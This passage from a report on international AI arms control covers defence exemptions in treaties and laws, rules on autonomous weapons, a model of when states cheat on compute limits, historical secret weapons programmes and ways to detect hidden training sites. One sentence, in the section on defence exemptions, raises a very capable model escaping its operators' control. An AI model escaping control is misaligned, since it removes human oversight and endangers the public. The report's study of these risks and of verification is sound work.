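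Large data centres may be an exception, because the chips needed to train a frontier model are hard to hide. An H100 uses up to 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need up to 70 megawatts before counting cooling and other equipment. A treaty could apply the same limit on total compute to every training run, so inspectors would need to know how large a run was but not whether it was civilian or military. They would also visit far fewer sites than if they had to check every computer that runs a model.

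A limit on all large training runs would stop civilian projects along with military ones, and Vaynman and Volpe start from the premise that states do not want to give up valuable civilian uses. Data centres also hold companies' trade secrets, and the same chips can train a model or run one for customers. Such a limit therefore depends on checks that measure computing without revealing its content, and on the limit being low enough to matter as algorithms improve. Even then, it would not restrict models that already exist.

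### The exemption for biological defence

The Biological Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1975, permits defensive work but provides no way to check it. Article I prohibits biological agents and toxins of types and in quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". The drafters had good reason to permit defensive work, because scientists need anthrax to test a vaccine against it, and engineers need biological agents to test detectors.

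The same argument can justify work that looks much like building a weapon. In September 2001 the New York Times reporters Judith Miller, Stephen Engelberg and William Broad revealed secret American projects of this kind. The CIA had built and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomb to learn how well it would spread its contents. Pentagon experts had assembled a small germ factory in the Nevada desert from equipment anyone could buy, to see whether terrorists could do it unnoticed. They had made harmless bacteria in it. The Pentagon also planned to reproduce a modified strain of anthrax that Russian scientists had made, to test the American vaccine against it.

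American officials said all of this was defensive and legal. Critics objected most to the bomb, because the treaty permits protective work with agents and toxins but separately bans weapons designed to deliver them for hostile purposes. Officials could answer that a copy built only for study had no hostile purpose. Both positions depend on what the builders intended, which outsiders could not see. If American intelligence had found the same three projects in Iran, it would probably have called them a weapons programme.

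There is no strong evidence that these American projects were a cover for an offensive programme, but the Soviet Union hid a large one behind permitted research. A draft protocol to the treaty would have added visits to declared sites, but the United States rejected it in July 2001. American officials said that inspections could expose biodefence work and company secrets without catching determined cheats. Faced with the choice Vaynman and Volpe describe, the United States preferred a treaty without inspections.

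The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, also allows protective research, but its exemption is much tighter. A state may hold no more than one tonne of the most dangerous listed chemicals for all permitted purposes. It must declare the sites that make them for protective work, and international inspectors visit those sites. Inspectors also visit ordinary chemical plants, even though the industry is enormous and many of its products have both civilian and military uses. A treaty may therefore be able to control even a difficult technology if it limits quantities and gives inspectors sites to visit.

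An exemption for AI defence would cause the same disputes as the one in the biological treaty. A cyber agency could train a model to break into networks and say, perhaps truthfully, that it was testing the security of its own networks. The agency would then have a tool for attack, as the CIA had a germ bomb. The chemical treaty's limit on stocks would not work for models, because anyone with the file can copy it, but a state could declare the site where it trained the model and accept a limit on the compute used there.

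### European law and the defence exclusions

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is among the broadest binding laws on AI. Article 2 excludes AI systems that organisations of any kind supply or use "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". A private company that builds a targeting system solely for a defence ministry is therefore exempt, as is the ministry. The Act's preamble justifies the exclusion on the grounds that the EU's treaties leave national security to each member state.

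The word "exclusively" narrows the exclusion. If a company sells the same system to armies and hospitals, the Act still covers it, and if an army lends a military system to the police for civilian work, the Act covers that use too. Commercial developers must also meet the Act's requirements for general-purpose models they put on the European market, including extra duties for the most powerful ones. Armed forces that buy those models benefit somewhat from the safety testing. A government that trained its own model in secret for military use would have no obligations under the Act.

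The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 members, opened an AI treaty for signature in September 2024. The treaty covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and states outside Europe can join. It excludes "matters relating to national defence", a phrase that also appears in the organisation's founding statute of 1949. Governments also need not apply the treaty to national security more broadly, though their activities in that area must still respect international law and human rights.

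### American rules on autonomous weapons

The United States has a rule specifically for its armed forces. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires designers of autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) explain in *The NDAA*, a commentary on the annual defence act, that the directive does not require a person to control the weapon by hand. A commander may study the area and decide to launch a weapon that then chooses and attacks targets by itself.

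The directive usually requires three senior officials to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins, and three to approve it again before it is used in operations. The 2023 text exempts certain weapons that intercept incoming attacks on bases or crewed vehicles from this review, as long as an operator supervises them and they target objects instead of people. An interceptor drone protecting an airfield could qualify, but the same drone would need review if the army wanted it to hunt vehicles by itself. The Pentagon can fairly easily base its rule on how a weapon is used because it is regulating its own staff, whose orders and equipment it can inspect.

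The deputy secretary can waive the review for any autonomous weapon when there is an "urgent military need". Congress has not banned these waivers, but it has made them more visible. According to Basumallik and colleagues, the Pentagon must now notify the defence committees within 30 days of granting one. The notice must be unclassified, describe the weapon and give the reasons for the waiver, though a classified annex can hold further details. Until the end of 2029, the Pentagon must also send an annual report on the lethal autonomous weapons it approves and deploys.

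The directive is internal policy, so the executive branch can rewrite it. On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered Hegseth to update it within 90 days and review it every year. Members of Congress have proposed firmer rules for the next defence act. The House draft would require procedures to identify the commander responsible for authorising, supervising and ending each use of force. The Senate draft is much more detailed but does not address the waiver.

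None of this limits the training of powerful models. Congress ordered the Pentagon to develop a way of assessing the AI models it uses, with the first assessments of major systems due by January 2028. But the definition of a major system leaves out anything with fewer than 500 users a year and anything still in research or testing. That would almost certainly exclude a secret project in its early years, and Basumallik and colleagues warn that it might also exclude the most capable systems.

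### Voluntary principles and the UN talks

The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023, and more than 50 states have endorsed it. They agree to review new weapons for legality, test systems throughout their lives, train the people who use them and keep the ability to switch off a system that misbehaves. China and Russia have not endorsed it. The declaration is not legally binding and does not provide for inspections, so it is mainly useful for spreading good practice among states that already want it.

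States have been discussing binding rules at the United Nations in Geneva for more than ten years, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty on arms that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so in practice each has a veto. In October 2026 Peru's ambassador, Elmer Schialer, proposed 15 days of negotiations in each of the next two years, with a "draft protocol" by 2028, according to Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*. A protocol would bind the states that joined it. On 29 October, 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on the subject.

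The treaty's review conference opened on 16 November. That day, Le Poidevin (2026) reported in *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* that the two countries looked set to resist binding rules, and they did. According to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), delegates reached a compromise on 21 November under which a group of government experts will draft "an international instrument" in 2027 and 2028. States will decide only after that whether it should be binding, whereas Schialer's proposal had at least named the legal form.

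The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia argued that the existing law of war already covers autonomous weapons. That law does apply, since it bans attacks on civilians whatever the weapon. But according to JURIST, most of the governments taking part thought it was not designed for automated decisions about targets. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the outcome and repeated its call for "meaningful human control" over force. The Swiss president of the conference, Julien Thöni, called the outcome a "significant step forward".

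Those 98 states could write a treaty elsewhere without the countries that object. Governments did this for anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, and the United States, Russia and China joined neither treaty. Such treaties can still discourage a weapon, but states are less likely to stick to them when an armed neighbour has not joined. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have left the mine treaty because of the threat from Russia.

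Even a binding protocol would cover only some military uses of AI, because the Geneva talks concern weapons that identify, select and attack targets without human intervention. A model used to plan a campaign, break codes or design better weapons would fall outside the scope of the talks as long as a person gave the final order to fire.

### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

The United States and China have discussed human control of AI directly, but so far in very general terms. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reported that at the White House in September 2026, Xi Jinping called for AI to stay "under human control" while Trump resisted curbs. The two governments still agreed to set up a channel for AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

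The US and Chinese leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), Trump said afterwards that they agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China's account said that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) adds that the leaders discussed superintelligence without defining it. Since Washington now uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, it is unclear whether the guardrails concern future systems far beyond human ability or the AI that armies already use.

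The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, gave the most specific account in a television interview the next day. He said humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He also said AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions", which is a much narrower promise. The first statement might require a person to approve every interception by an air-defence drone, whereas the second could allow a general to approve an offensive and leave thousands of later decisions to machines. Being "involved" could also mean as little as pressing a button when a model recommends it.

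The promise did not appear in any written statement after the talks (Voice of America, 2026, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*). A week later, neither side had explained how it would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). Two years earlier, Joe Biden and Xi had agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments had included that in their published accounts. That agreement also lacked inspections, but each side could hold the other to its published words. The Shenzhen understanding may be a useful start to negotiations, but as a limit on either army it is weaker than Directive 3000.09.

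Britain wants a broader agreement. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI and said Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact". The announcement, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026), lists four subjects: human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial use. Armed forces would find disclosure and independent checks the hardest to accept. Negotiators could get more signatures by leaving defence out, as the Europeans did, but the compact would not then cover governments' most secret work.

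### Should defence be exempt?

Governments have serious reasons for exempting defence. A rule that slows down air defence can lead to deaths within days. A spokesperson for the American counter-drone task force said the task force would not accept "a slow-moving bureaucracy when faced with a fast-moving threat" (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*). Approvals for counter-drone weapons have historically been slow (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). Some defences also need to act faster than people can. A ship that detects a missile 25 kilometres away, approaching at 300 metres per second, has 83 seconds to identify it and shoot it down.

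Inspections could make a country less safe, since an inspector who learns how an air-defence network recognises targets also learns how to fool it. If Jervis was right that strong defences ease the security dilemma, a treaty that discouraged them could increase the pressure to strike first. Governments might also refuse to sign rules that bind their armed forces, and the EU might have no AI Act if it had insisted on regulating its members' armies.

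The objection to exempting defence is that the term can cover almost anything a defence ministry does, including preparing an attack. A broad exemption would also let a company facing a limit on its civilian work continue under a military contract. Rivals would see large data centres that no rule covered and would have to guess what was inside. Some of the dangers do not depend on a model's purpose. A very capable model that escaped its operators' control would still be dangerous if they had trained it to protect a power grid.

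Most of the arguments for an exemption concern finished defensive systems, which have to work quickly and whose details have to stay secret. They apply much less to training new frontier models, which is slow and could be limited by size, whatever the model's purpose. A treaty could therefore leave interceptors, warning systems and software repair to each state's own rules while applying the same compute limit to civilian and military training. Armed forces would object that they need the newest models to defend their networks, and after the events of 2026 that objection would have some merit. The treaty could allow them a fixed amount of extra compute at declared sites, similar to the one-tonne allowance for chemicals. This would be less than they want, but other states would know how large it was.

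## When does a state gain by building a weapon in secret?

A state that has accepted a limit on AI, such as a cap on training compute, has a reason to break it in secret if its likely gain from success is greater than its likely loss from discovery. The choice depends on how well others can monitor the state and how much its leaders think they could gain. Governments have taken this risk before with biological and nuclear weapons, and some hid their programmes for many years.

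### The cheating condition

Let *G* be what a state gains if its secret programme succeeds, *L* what it loses if others catch it, and *d* the chance that they do, with both *G* and *L* compared with keeping the agreement. The programme succeeds with probability 1 − *d*, so cheating pays when

(1 − *d*) × *G* > *d* × *L*

Rearranging this shows that a state is deterred only if *d* is greater than *G*/(*G* + *L*). If the gain equals the loss, the chance that others catch the violator must be above 0.5. If the gain is nine times the loss, it must be above 0.9.

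A government that expects a decisive lead from AI therefore needs closer watching than one that expects only a modest advantage. It may also expect a smaller loss if it would soon be strong enough to ignore sanctions, as Shulman and Armstrong feared. If *G* is nine times *L*, other states could bring the required chance of detection back down to 0.5 only by making the penalty nine times as large, and they may not have penalties that severe.

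Detection deters a state only if it expects to be punished when caught. If other states punished only half of the violations they found, a violator that was certain to be detected would still have a 0.5 chance of escaping punishment, and with *G* equal to *L* it could expect to do equally well by violating or complying. Deterrence also depends on the chance of detection that the violator expects, rather than the true chance. An intelligence agency could strengthen deterrence by showing how much it can see, but this would reveal what the violator needs to hide.

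A programme is also harder to keep secret the longer it takes. Suppose other states have a 20 per cent chance of discovering it each year. They would have about a 67 per cent chance of discovering a five-year programme before it is finished, but only a 20 per cent chance of discovering a one-year programme.

### How the odds change during a pause

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) applies this reasoning to two countries that agree to pause frontier AI development for three years. Each country's outcome is worth 2.5 if both comply, 3.2 if it secretly advances and the other does not respond, and 1.0 if both race. Cheating therefore gains a country 0.7 if it goes undetected and loses it 1.5 if it is detected and leads to a race, so complying is the better choice when the chance of detection is above about 0.32. These values are illustrative, not estimates of what a real government would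 gain or lose.

The rival also has to detect the violation in time. In Gan's example, one country starts six months ahead. If the other cheats from the first day of the pause, it needs 12 months to catch up, because most of its progress comes from copying the leader and there is less to copy as the gap closes. Both countries keep adding computers during the pause, so a secret programme that starts a year into the pause needs only 8.6 months, and one that starts after two years needs 5.7, although the visible gap between the countries has not changed.

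If inspectors detect a violation at an average rate of *m* per month, their chance of detecting it within *w* months is 1 − e^(−*mw*). At the start of the pause, a rate of 0.032 per month is enough to deter cheating, but after two years the rate must roughly double, to 0.067. With the monitoring costs Gan assumed, the agreement stops being worth its cost after 18.9 months. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement could last until month 31.8. If it cost twice as much, neither country would join.

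A pause that satisfies this condition is still risky, because at a detection chance of 0.32 a country that cheated would succeed 68 per cent of the time. The pause holds only because cheating is slightly worse for a country than complying. To cut a cheater's chance of success to 10 per cent, inspectors would need six times the rate of discovery that deterrence requires at the start. States that believe a single successful violation would be disastrous would probably want a rate closer to this higher one.

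Gan's dates also assume that overtaking a paused leader is decisive in itself and that computing power doubles every six months. But a short spell in second place might not matter, because in the same example a leader that noticed nothing and waited out the full three years would still reach the most advanced level of AI first. If computing power doubled every three months, the agreement would last only 10.9 months, which suggests that a treaty limiting the supply of new chips would last longer than one limiting only their use.

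### What inspectors might learn

Inspections raise the chance of detection, but Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that they are also the main obstacle to arms control. Inspections must be thorough enough to reassure the rival without revealing so much that the rival could exploit it in a war. Suppose inspectors must visit 50 military sites a year to deter cheating, but after 30 visits the rival would know enough about the defences to make an attack attractive. Then no number of visits is both reassuring and safe, even if both governments sincerely want to limit their weapons.

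In Coe and Vaynman's model, a state first decides whether to open itself to monitoring. If it stays closed, its rival has to rely on spies, satellites and intercepted messages, and a deal is possible if these methods are good enough relative to the temptation to cheat. Otherwise the state has to open up, and a deal is possible only if doing so does not reveal too much. If inspections revealed nothing except violations, a deal would always be possible, however strong the temptation, because the state could admit more inspectors. Coe and Vaynman show in an appendix that the main results also hold when both sides can arm.

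Arms control between the world wars fits this account. The great powers limited battleships without inspections, because each one took years to build in an open yard where spies could see it. They failed to agree on limits for armies and air forces, which would have required inspectors. Britain resisted inspection partly because its stocks of war material were dangerously low. The head of its navy worried about exposing the "bareness of the cupboard", which might have led France to doubt British promises of protection.

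In the 1963 test ban, states limited only what they could check. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) reports that early that year the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States asked for seven. The inspections were for underground nuclear tests, which instruments could not always distinguish from earthquakes. A cheater might also muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large cavity. The two sides never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed in August banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground. Countries could detect atmospheric tests abroad by collecting radioactive debris. The treaty greatly reduced fallout but did little to slow the development of weapons, and the United States carried out most of its nuclear tests after signing it.

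Better technology later made other limits possible. A proposed freeze on missiles failed in 1964, but similar talks produced an agreement in 1972. Coe and Vaynman attribute the difference to the arrival of good satellite surveillance. In talks on the INF Treaty, the United States first demanded inspections anywhere at any time, then realised it did not want Soviet inspectors in its own most sensitive factories. The two sides settled on narrower checks. At one Soviet missile factory, a sensor could show whether a departing missile was of a banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

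Governments may also use the fear of spying as an excuse. Daley draws on the historian Nancy Gallagher's work to argue that opponents of a test ban used real uncertainty about hidden explosions to demand near-perfect verification. The figures of three and seven inspections were judgements about how much risk a government would accept, not scientific results, so better instruments alone might not have settled the disagreement.

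Daley expects inspectors checking an AI data centre to learn how quickly the country could bring more chips into use and which sites support its security services. They could also store harmless-looking records and analyse them years later with better AI. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues, however, that an agreement on superintelligence would be so valuable that states would probably accept losing some secrets. That is plausible for a government that fears the technology itself. But a government that expects superintelligence to be decisive also has more to gain from cheating, so its rivals would demand more intrusive inspections.

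### When knowing more makes a race riskier

Information about a rival can make a race more dangerous even when it gives nobody a target to attack. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and *µ* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster that harms everyone.

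A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures the enmity between them. When *e* is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Each team chooses the safety level that is best for it given what the others choose. The table shows the chance of disaster for two teams with an enmity of 1, calculated from the model's formulas.

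| Range of capability (*µ*) | Teams know nobody's capability | Each team knows only its own | Both teams know both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |

When *µ* is 2 and nobody knows anything, a team that lowers its safety from 1 to 0.99 raises its chance of winning by half a percentage point. But it would have won half the time anyway, and those wins now carry a 1 per cent chance of disaster, which offsets the half-point gain. Both teams therefore stay fully safe.

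A team that knows only its own capability can be careful if it is strong, because it will probably win. Weak teams take large risks, but they win only when the other team is even weaker. If both capabilities are public, the danger comes from close races. The leader's safety level falls to its lead divided by *e*, the enmity between the teams, so when *e* is 1, a lead of 0.2 means a safety level of 0.2 and an 80 per cent chance of disaster. Publishing capabilities can make things worse, but Armstrong and colleagues found that public information could be safer than private when enmity is low and cutting corners matters more than skill.

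The result depends on the strong assumptions that the best score always wins, capabilities never change, precautions always slow a team down, and the teams choose once and cannot make agreements. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (2023) relaxes the first assumption by adding luck. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager found that public information is riskier than private information only when a small lead is very likely to bring victory. In the case they plotted, public information becomes safer when luck matters enough that a team ahead by 0.1 would win less than about 65 per cent of the time.

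Revealing a new technology can spur a rival to speed up, as when the public launch of Sputnik in 1957 pushed the United States to hurry its own satellite programme. But secrecy about Soviet missiles also encouraged a race. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe how the US Air Force estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, a belief Khrushchev encouraged by boasting that his factories turned them out "like sausages". In 1961 the United States learned that the Soviet Union had only four such missiles, compared with its own 40.

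People may also take risks because they are behind, not only because the race is close. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people chose between safe and unsafe development in a game of at least five rounds, without knowing when it would end. Those who fell behind tended to choose unsafe development. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that fear of lagging could similarly lead officials to accept a double-digit percentage chance of losing control of AI.

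States may still benefit from verification. Armstrong and colleagues studied the effects of knowing how capable a rival is, whereas a treaty depends on knowing whether the rival has stopped. Two economic models suggest that this second kind of knowledge usually helps. In *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), a developer learns only after a delay that its competitor has stopped. If the delay is long enough, both may keep going until disaster is certain, because neither would respond in time if the other stopped first. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), developers can hide new capabilities until they deploy them. The longer they can hide them, the larger the lead one can build before the other reacts, and the harder it is to keep both at a safe pace.

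Both models concern companies, though the economists think they may also apply to the United States and China. They found an exception when the two sides trust each other only moderately, in which case slightly faster detection can tempt each to wait for the other to stop first. Much faster detection removes the problem. Under a well-designed treaty, each side would therefore learn quickly whether the other had stopped, but as little as possible about how close the other was to a breakthrough. Inspectors would find this difficult, since the same records of chip use could show both.

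### Secret programmes in practice

The best-known cases show how much the odds of discovery have varied.

| Case | Scale | How outsiders learned the truth | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet biological weapons, from 1973 to about 1992 | Dozens of sites and tens of thousands of staff | A senior scientist defected in 1989 | About 16 years |
| Iraqi nuclear weapons, from about 1982 to 1991 | More than 20 sites | Inspectors gained access after the Gulf War | About 9 years |
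| Suspected Iraqi weapons, 2003 | No active programme | A search of the occupied country | About 18 months after the invasion |
| Syrian nuclear reactor, from about 2001 to 2007 | One reactor | Israeli intelligence obtained photographs from inside | About 6 years |

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then expanded its weapons programme. In 1973 it set up Biopreparat, an organisation that appeared to do civilian work on medicines and vaccines. Anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk in April 1979 and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States publicly questioned that story in 1980, but outside scientists could not establish the cause for more than a decade. Vladimir Pasechnik, the head of a Biopreparat institute, gave the first detailed account of the wider programme after he defected to Britain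 in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992.

The cheating condition explains this case fairly well. If the chance of discovery is 0.1, for example, a state gains by cheating whenever success is worth more than about a ninth of the penalty. The treaty had no inspections, and the penalty was small. Even after Pasechnik's defection, the American and British governments raised the matter with Moscow privately because they did not want to damage relations with a reforming Soviet leader. Soviet officials also had another motive. Ken Alibek, who became Biopreparat's deputy head, later recalled believing that the United States had kept its own programme and was lying about it.

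Iraq promised not to build nuclear weapons when it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. After Israel bombed its Osirak reactor in June 1981, Iraq began a secret effort to enrich uranium, partly with large electromagnets of a kind the United States had used in the 1940s and then abandoned. International inspectors regularly checked the nuclear material Iraq had declared, but they had no access to the buildings where the secret work went on. When the Gulf War began in January 1991, American planners had two nuclear sites on their target list, but inspectors later found more than 20.

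The inspectors succeeded because Iraq had lost a war and had to let them in. In June 1991 they photographed lorries carrying away parts of the enrichment machines, and that September they seized documents on the design of a bomb. Iraq still held back other secrets. In July 1995 it admitted making biological agents, after the inspectors traced its unexplained imports of material for growing bacteria. The defection of Saddam Hussein's son-in-law that August, over a family quarrel, led Iraq to reveal far more. Coe and Vaynman give the inspectors too little credit when they say that outsiders discovered these other secrets, including most of the biological weapons programme, only after the defection.

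### Suspicion without a programme

By 2003 Iraq's record of concealment had made its innocence hard to prove. In *Known Unknowns*, Debs and Monteiro (2014) explain how such suspicion can lead to war. If every state could see its rivals arming, the threat of attack would deter any sudden shift in power, and nobody would have to carry it out. When arming is hidden, a state may be tempted to finish a weapon before its rivals can stop it. Its rivals know this, so they may attack first without conclusive evidence.

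An inspection that finds nothing reassures a government only if the government believes that inspectors would have found a secret programme had there been one. Suppose a government thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a rival has a secret programme, and inspectors then find nothing. The government should lower its estimate to about 9 per cent if the inspectors would have found a real programme 90 per cent of the time, but only to about 44 per cent if they would have found it 20 per cent of the time.

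The United States was in roughly the second position. Its intelligence agencies concluded in 2002 that Iraq was still pursuing banned weapons. According to Coe and Vaynman, this was almost entirely a presumption. The agencies expected Iraq to hide its work well, so the lack of direct evidence did not surprise them. Inspectors returned that November and carried out hundreds of visits without finding an active programme. The United States and its allies invaded in March 2003. The Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country afterwards, reported in autumn 2004 that Iraq had no stockpiles and had suspended its programmes by 1996, though Saddam hoped to restart them once sanctions ended.

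Coe and Vaynman argue that Saddam obstructed inspectors because he feared for his life. The CIA had placed agents in earlier inspection teams while the United States was supporting plots against him. The palaces that inspectors wanted to search were also his homes, and the office in charge of hiding weapons also ran his bodyguard. American officials concluded from the obstruction that he was hiding weapons.

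Debs and Monteiro doubt that inspections could have proved that Iraq had no weapons programme. Coe and Vaynman reply that inspectors could have watched every possible site continuously, for a small fraction of what the war cost, if Saddam had felt safe enough to allow it. Both accounts treat uncertainty about Iraq's weapons as a main cause of the invasion. But even complete proof might not have satisfied the US officials who wanted Saddam gone. The United States had made removing him its official policy in 1998, and by early 2003 Iraq was already letting inspectors into the palaces.

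The Syrian case, four years later, had the opposite mix of evidence. Syria began building a reactor in its eastern desert in about 2001, with North Korean help, and hid its shape behind false walls and a roof. American analysts saw the building in satellite images but could not tell what it was. In early 2007 Israel obtained photographs of the inside showing a reactor suited to making plutonium. American intelligence had high confidence that it was a reactor but low confidence that Syria had a weapons programme, because nobody had found a plant for separating the plutonium. After the mistake over Iraq, President George W. Bush declined to bomb it. Israel destroyed the reactor on 6 September, apparently before it had started operating.

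The building went unidentified for six years, a long time for something so large, but it was still discovered early enough to stop the project. The Soviet programme, by contrast, was producing weapons long before outsiders could describe it.

### What the known cases leave out

These cases are a biased sample because historians can study only the secret programmes that somebody found or a government later admitted. If 20 states had run secret programmes and only five had been caught, the public record would contain just those five, and secrecy would appear to have failed every time. The average time to discovery is also misleading because it leaves out programmes that remain hidden.

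South Africa's case shows how easily a successful secret programme could be missing from the historical record. The country assembled its first nuclear bomb in 1979 and had six by 1990. The United States suspected the programme and stopped exporting nuclear fuel to South Africa, but according to Emery-Xu and colleagues, other states did not realise how far the programme had gone. South Africa dismantled the bombs, and outsiders might still be arguing about whether they had existed if its president had not announced them in 1993.

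The record also leaves out some successes of deterrence and intelligence. A government that considers cheating and decides against it may leave no trace, and states sometimes settle violations quietly. In 1988 the United States pressed Taiwan to shut down secret nuclear work after a Taiwanese scientist working for the CIA left with evidence. Little of this was public for many years.

The two biases push in opposite directions, and nobody knows which is larger. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) reports a current consensus that detection has a meaningful advantage over secret nuclear programmes, but predicts that AI will make the future balance much more uncertain. Even the present advantage is hard to measure, because any programmes that remain undetected are missing from the evidence.

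### How AI differs from nuclear and biological weapons

A secret AI programme would in some ways be easier to find than a biological one, which may need only a few rooms and ordinary equipment. An AI programme needs many chips and a lot of electricity, which makes it more like uranium enrichment. But data centres are much more common than enrichment plants. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) estimates that a state making an active effort could hide a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

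Outsiders will probably have much less time to detect a secret AI programme. They took between six and 16 years to get solid evidence of the three real programmes in the table, while a violator in Gan's example needs 12 months at most. Even an intelligence agency ten times faster than in the Soviet case would need about 19 months.

A state can also use a secret AI system without revealing it. A model that breaks codes or speeds up weapons research could be useful for years without any public sign. Nuclear weapons, by contrast, deter an attack only if other countries know or suspect that they exist, and a state that wants to be sure of a new design has to test it, which others can detect. Syria lost its project when Israel bombed the reactor, but destroying the site where a model was trained may not eliminate the model, because a state that had finished training it could already have copied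 it elsewhere.

Nuclear arms control had another advantage that AI may lack. Daley notes that some agreements between the superpowers rested on both sides accepting rough parity, since each could destroy the other regardless. A small violation therefore gained either side little. If the leading country in AI expects a permanent advantage, it has no such reason to accept parity, and it may not want to give its rival any warning. States are more likely to agree to monitoring if they think any lead will be brief.

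Human sources may also become scarcer. Pasechnik, Saddam's son-in-law and the Taiwanese scientist all exposed work that satellites and routine inspections had missed or could not explain. The Soviet programme employed tens of thousands of people, any of whom might have talked. As AI agents take over more of the research, a secret AI programme could need far fewer people, which would reduce the risk that one of them will defect.

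## How could a secret state AI programme be detected?

A state that trains a frontier model in secret has to obtain chips, house and power them, and pay people who know how to use them. Other states can look for traces of each step, but almost every trace also has an innocent explanation. A convincing case therefore usually needs several traces that point to the same place. Large training programmes are fairly exposed to this kind of search, but research that improves AI methods can be much smaller and harder to find.

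| Trace | Who can observe it | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Chip production and purchases | Manufacturers, customs officers, banks | Resale, stockpiling or a growing civilian industry |
| Construction | Local officials and anyone with satellite images | An ordinary data centre, warehouse or factory |
| Electricity and heat | Grid operators, and states with infrared satellites | A smelter, chemical works or cryptocurrency mine |
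| Network traffic | Telecoms companies and signals intelligence agencies | Cloud services and backups |
| Staff | Colleagues, recruiters and human sources | Commercial secrecy or a change of job |
| Spending | Auditors, banks and intelligence agencies | Other classified projects |
| New capabilities | Users, rivals and victims of cyberattacks | Better algorithms, or copying from a public model |

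### Chips and buildings

Investigators can start with chip factories because few companies can make advanced AI chips. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Investigators can compare the number of chips produced with the number in known data centres. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) also suggests looking for a surge in a region's chip imports beyond what its declared sites need. A gap shows that chips are unaccounted for, but they may be with a dealer or a small company that nobody has counted.

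A large data centre is visible long before it opens, and analysts can follow its construction from land clearing to the finished roof. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes three features that together distinguish a data centre from a warehouse or factory: cooling equipment outside the building or on its roof, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation.

Satellite images can expose false claims about a site. In April 2025 the developer of a data centre at Ajman in the United Arab Emirates announced that its steel structures were complete. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* found that an image from earlier that month showed unfinished foundations. It also concludes that publicly available images are better for following a known site than for finding an unknown one.

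Epoch AI estimated on 3 December 2026 that its public database covered 46 per cent of the world's AI compute, with a plausible range of 30 to 79 per cent. Many of the companies in the database had announced their sites or filed permits, so the figure is weak evidence of how well the same methods would find a site that a government was hiding. Intelligence agencies have secret sources and better satellites, but outsiders cannot tell how much these improve detection.

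### Electricity and heat

If a state ran 100,000 H100 chips, the chips alone would use up to 70 megawatts. A common figure of 1.4 kilowatts per chip, which includes the rest of the servers and the network, gives a total of 140 megawatts. In *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) estimate about 150 megawatts before cooling.

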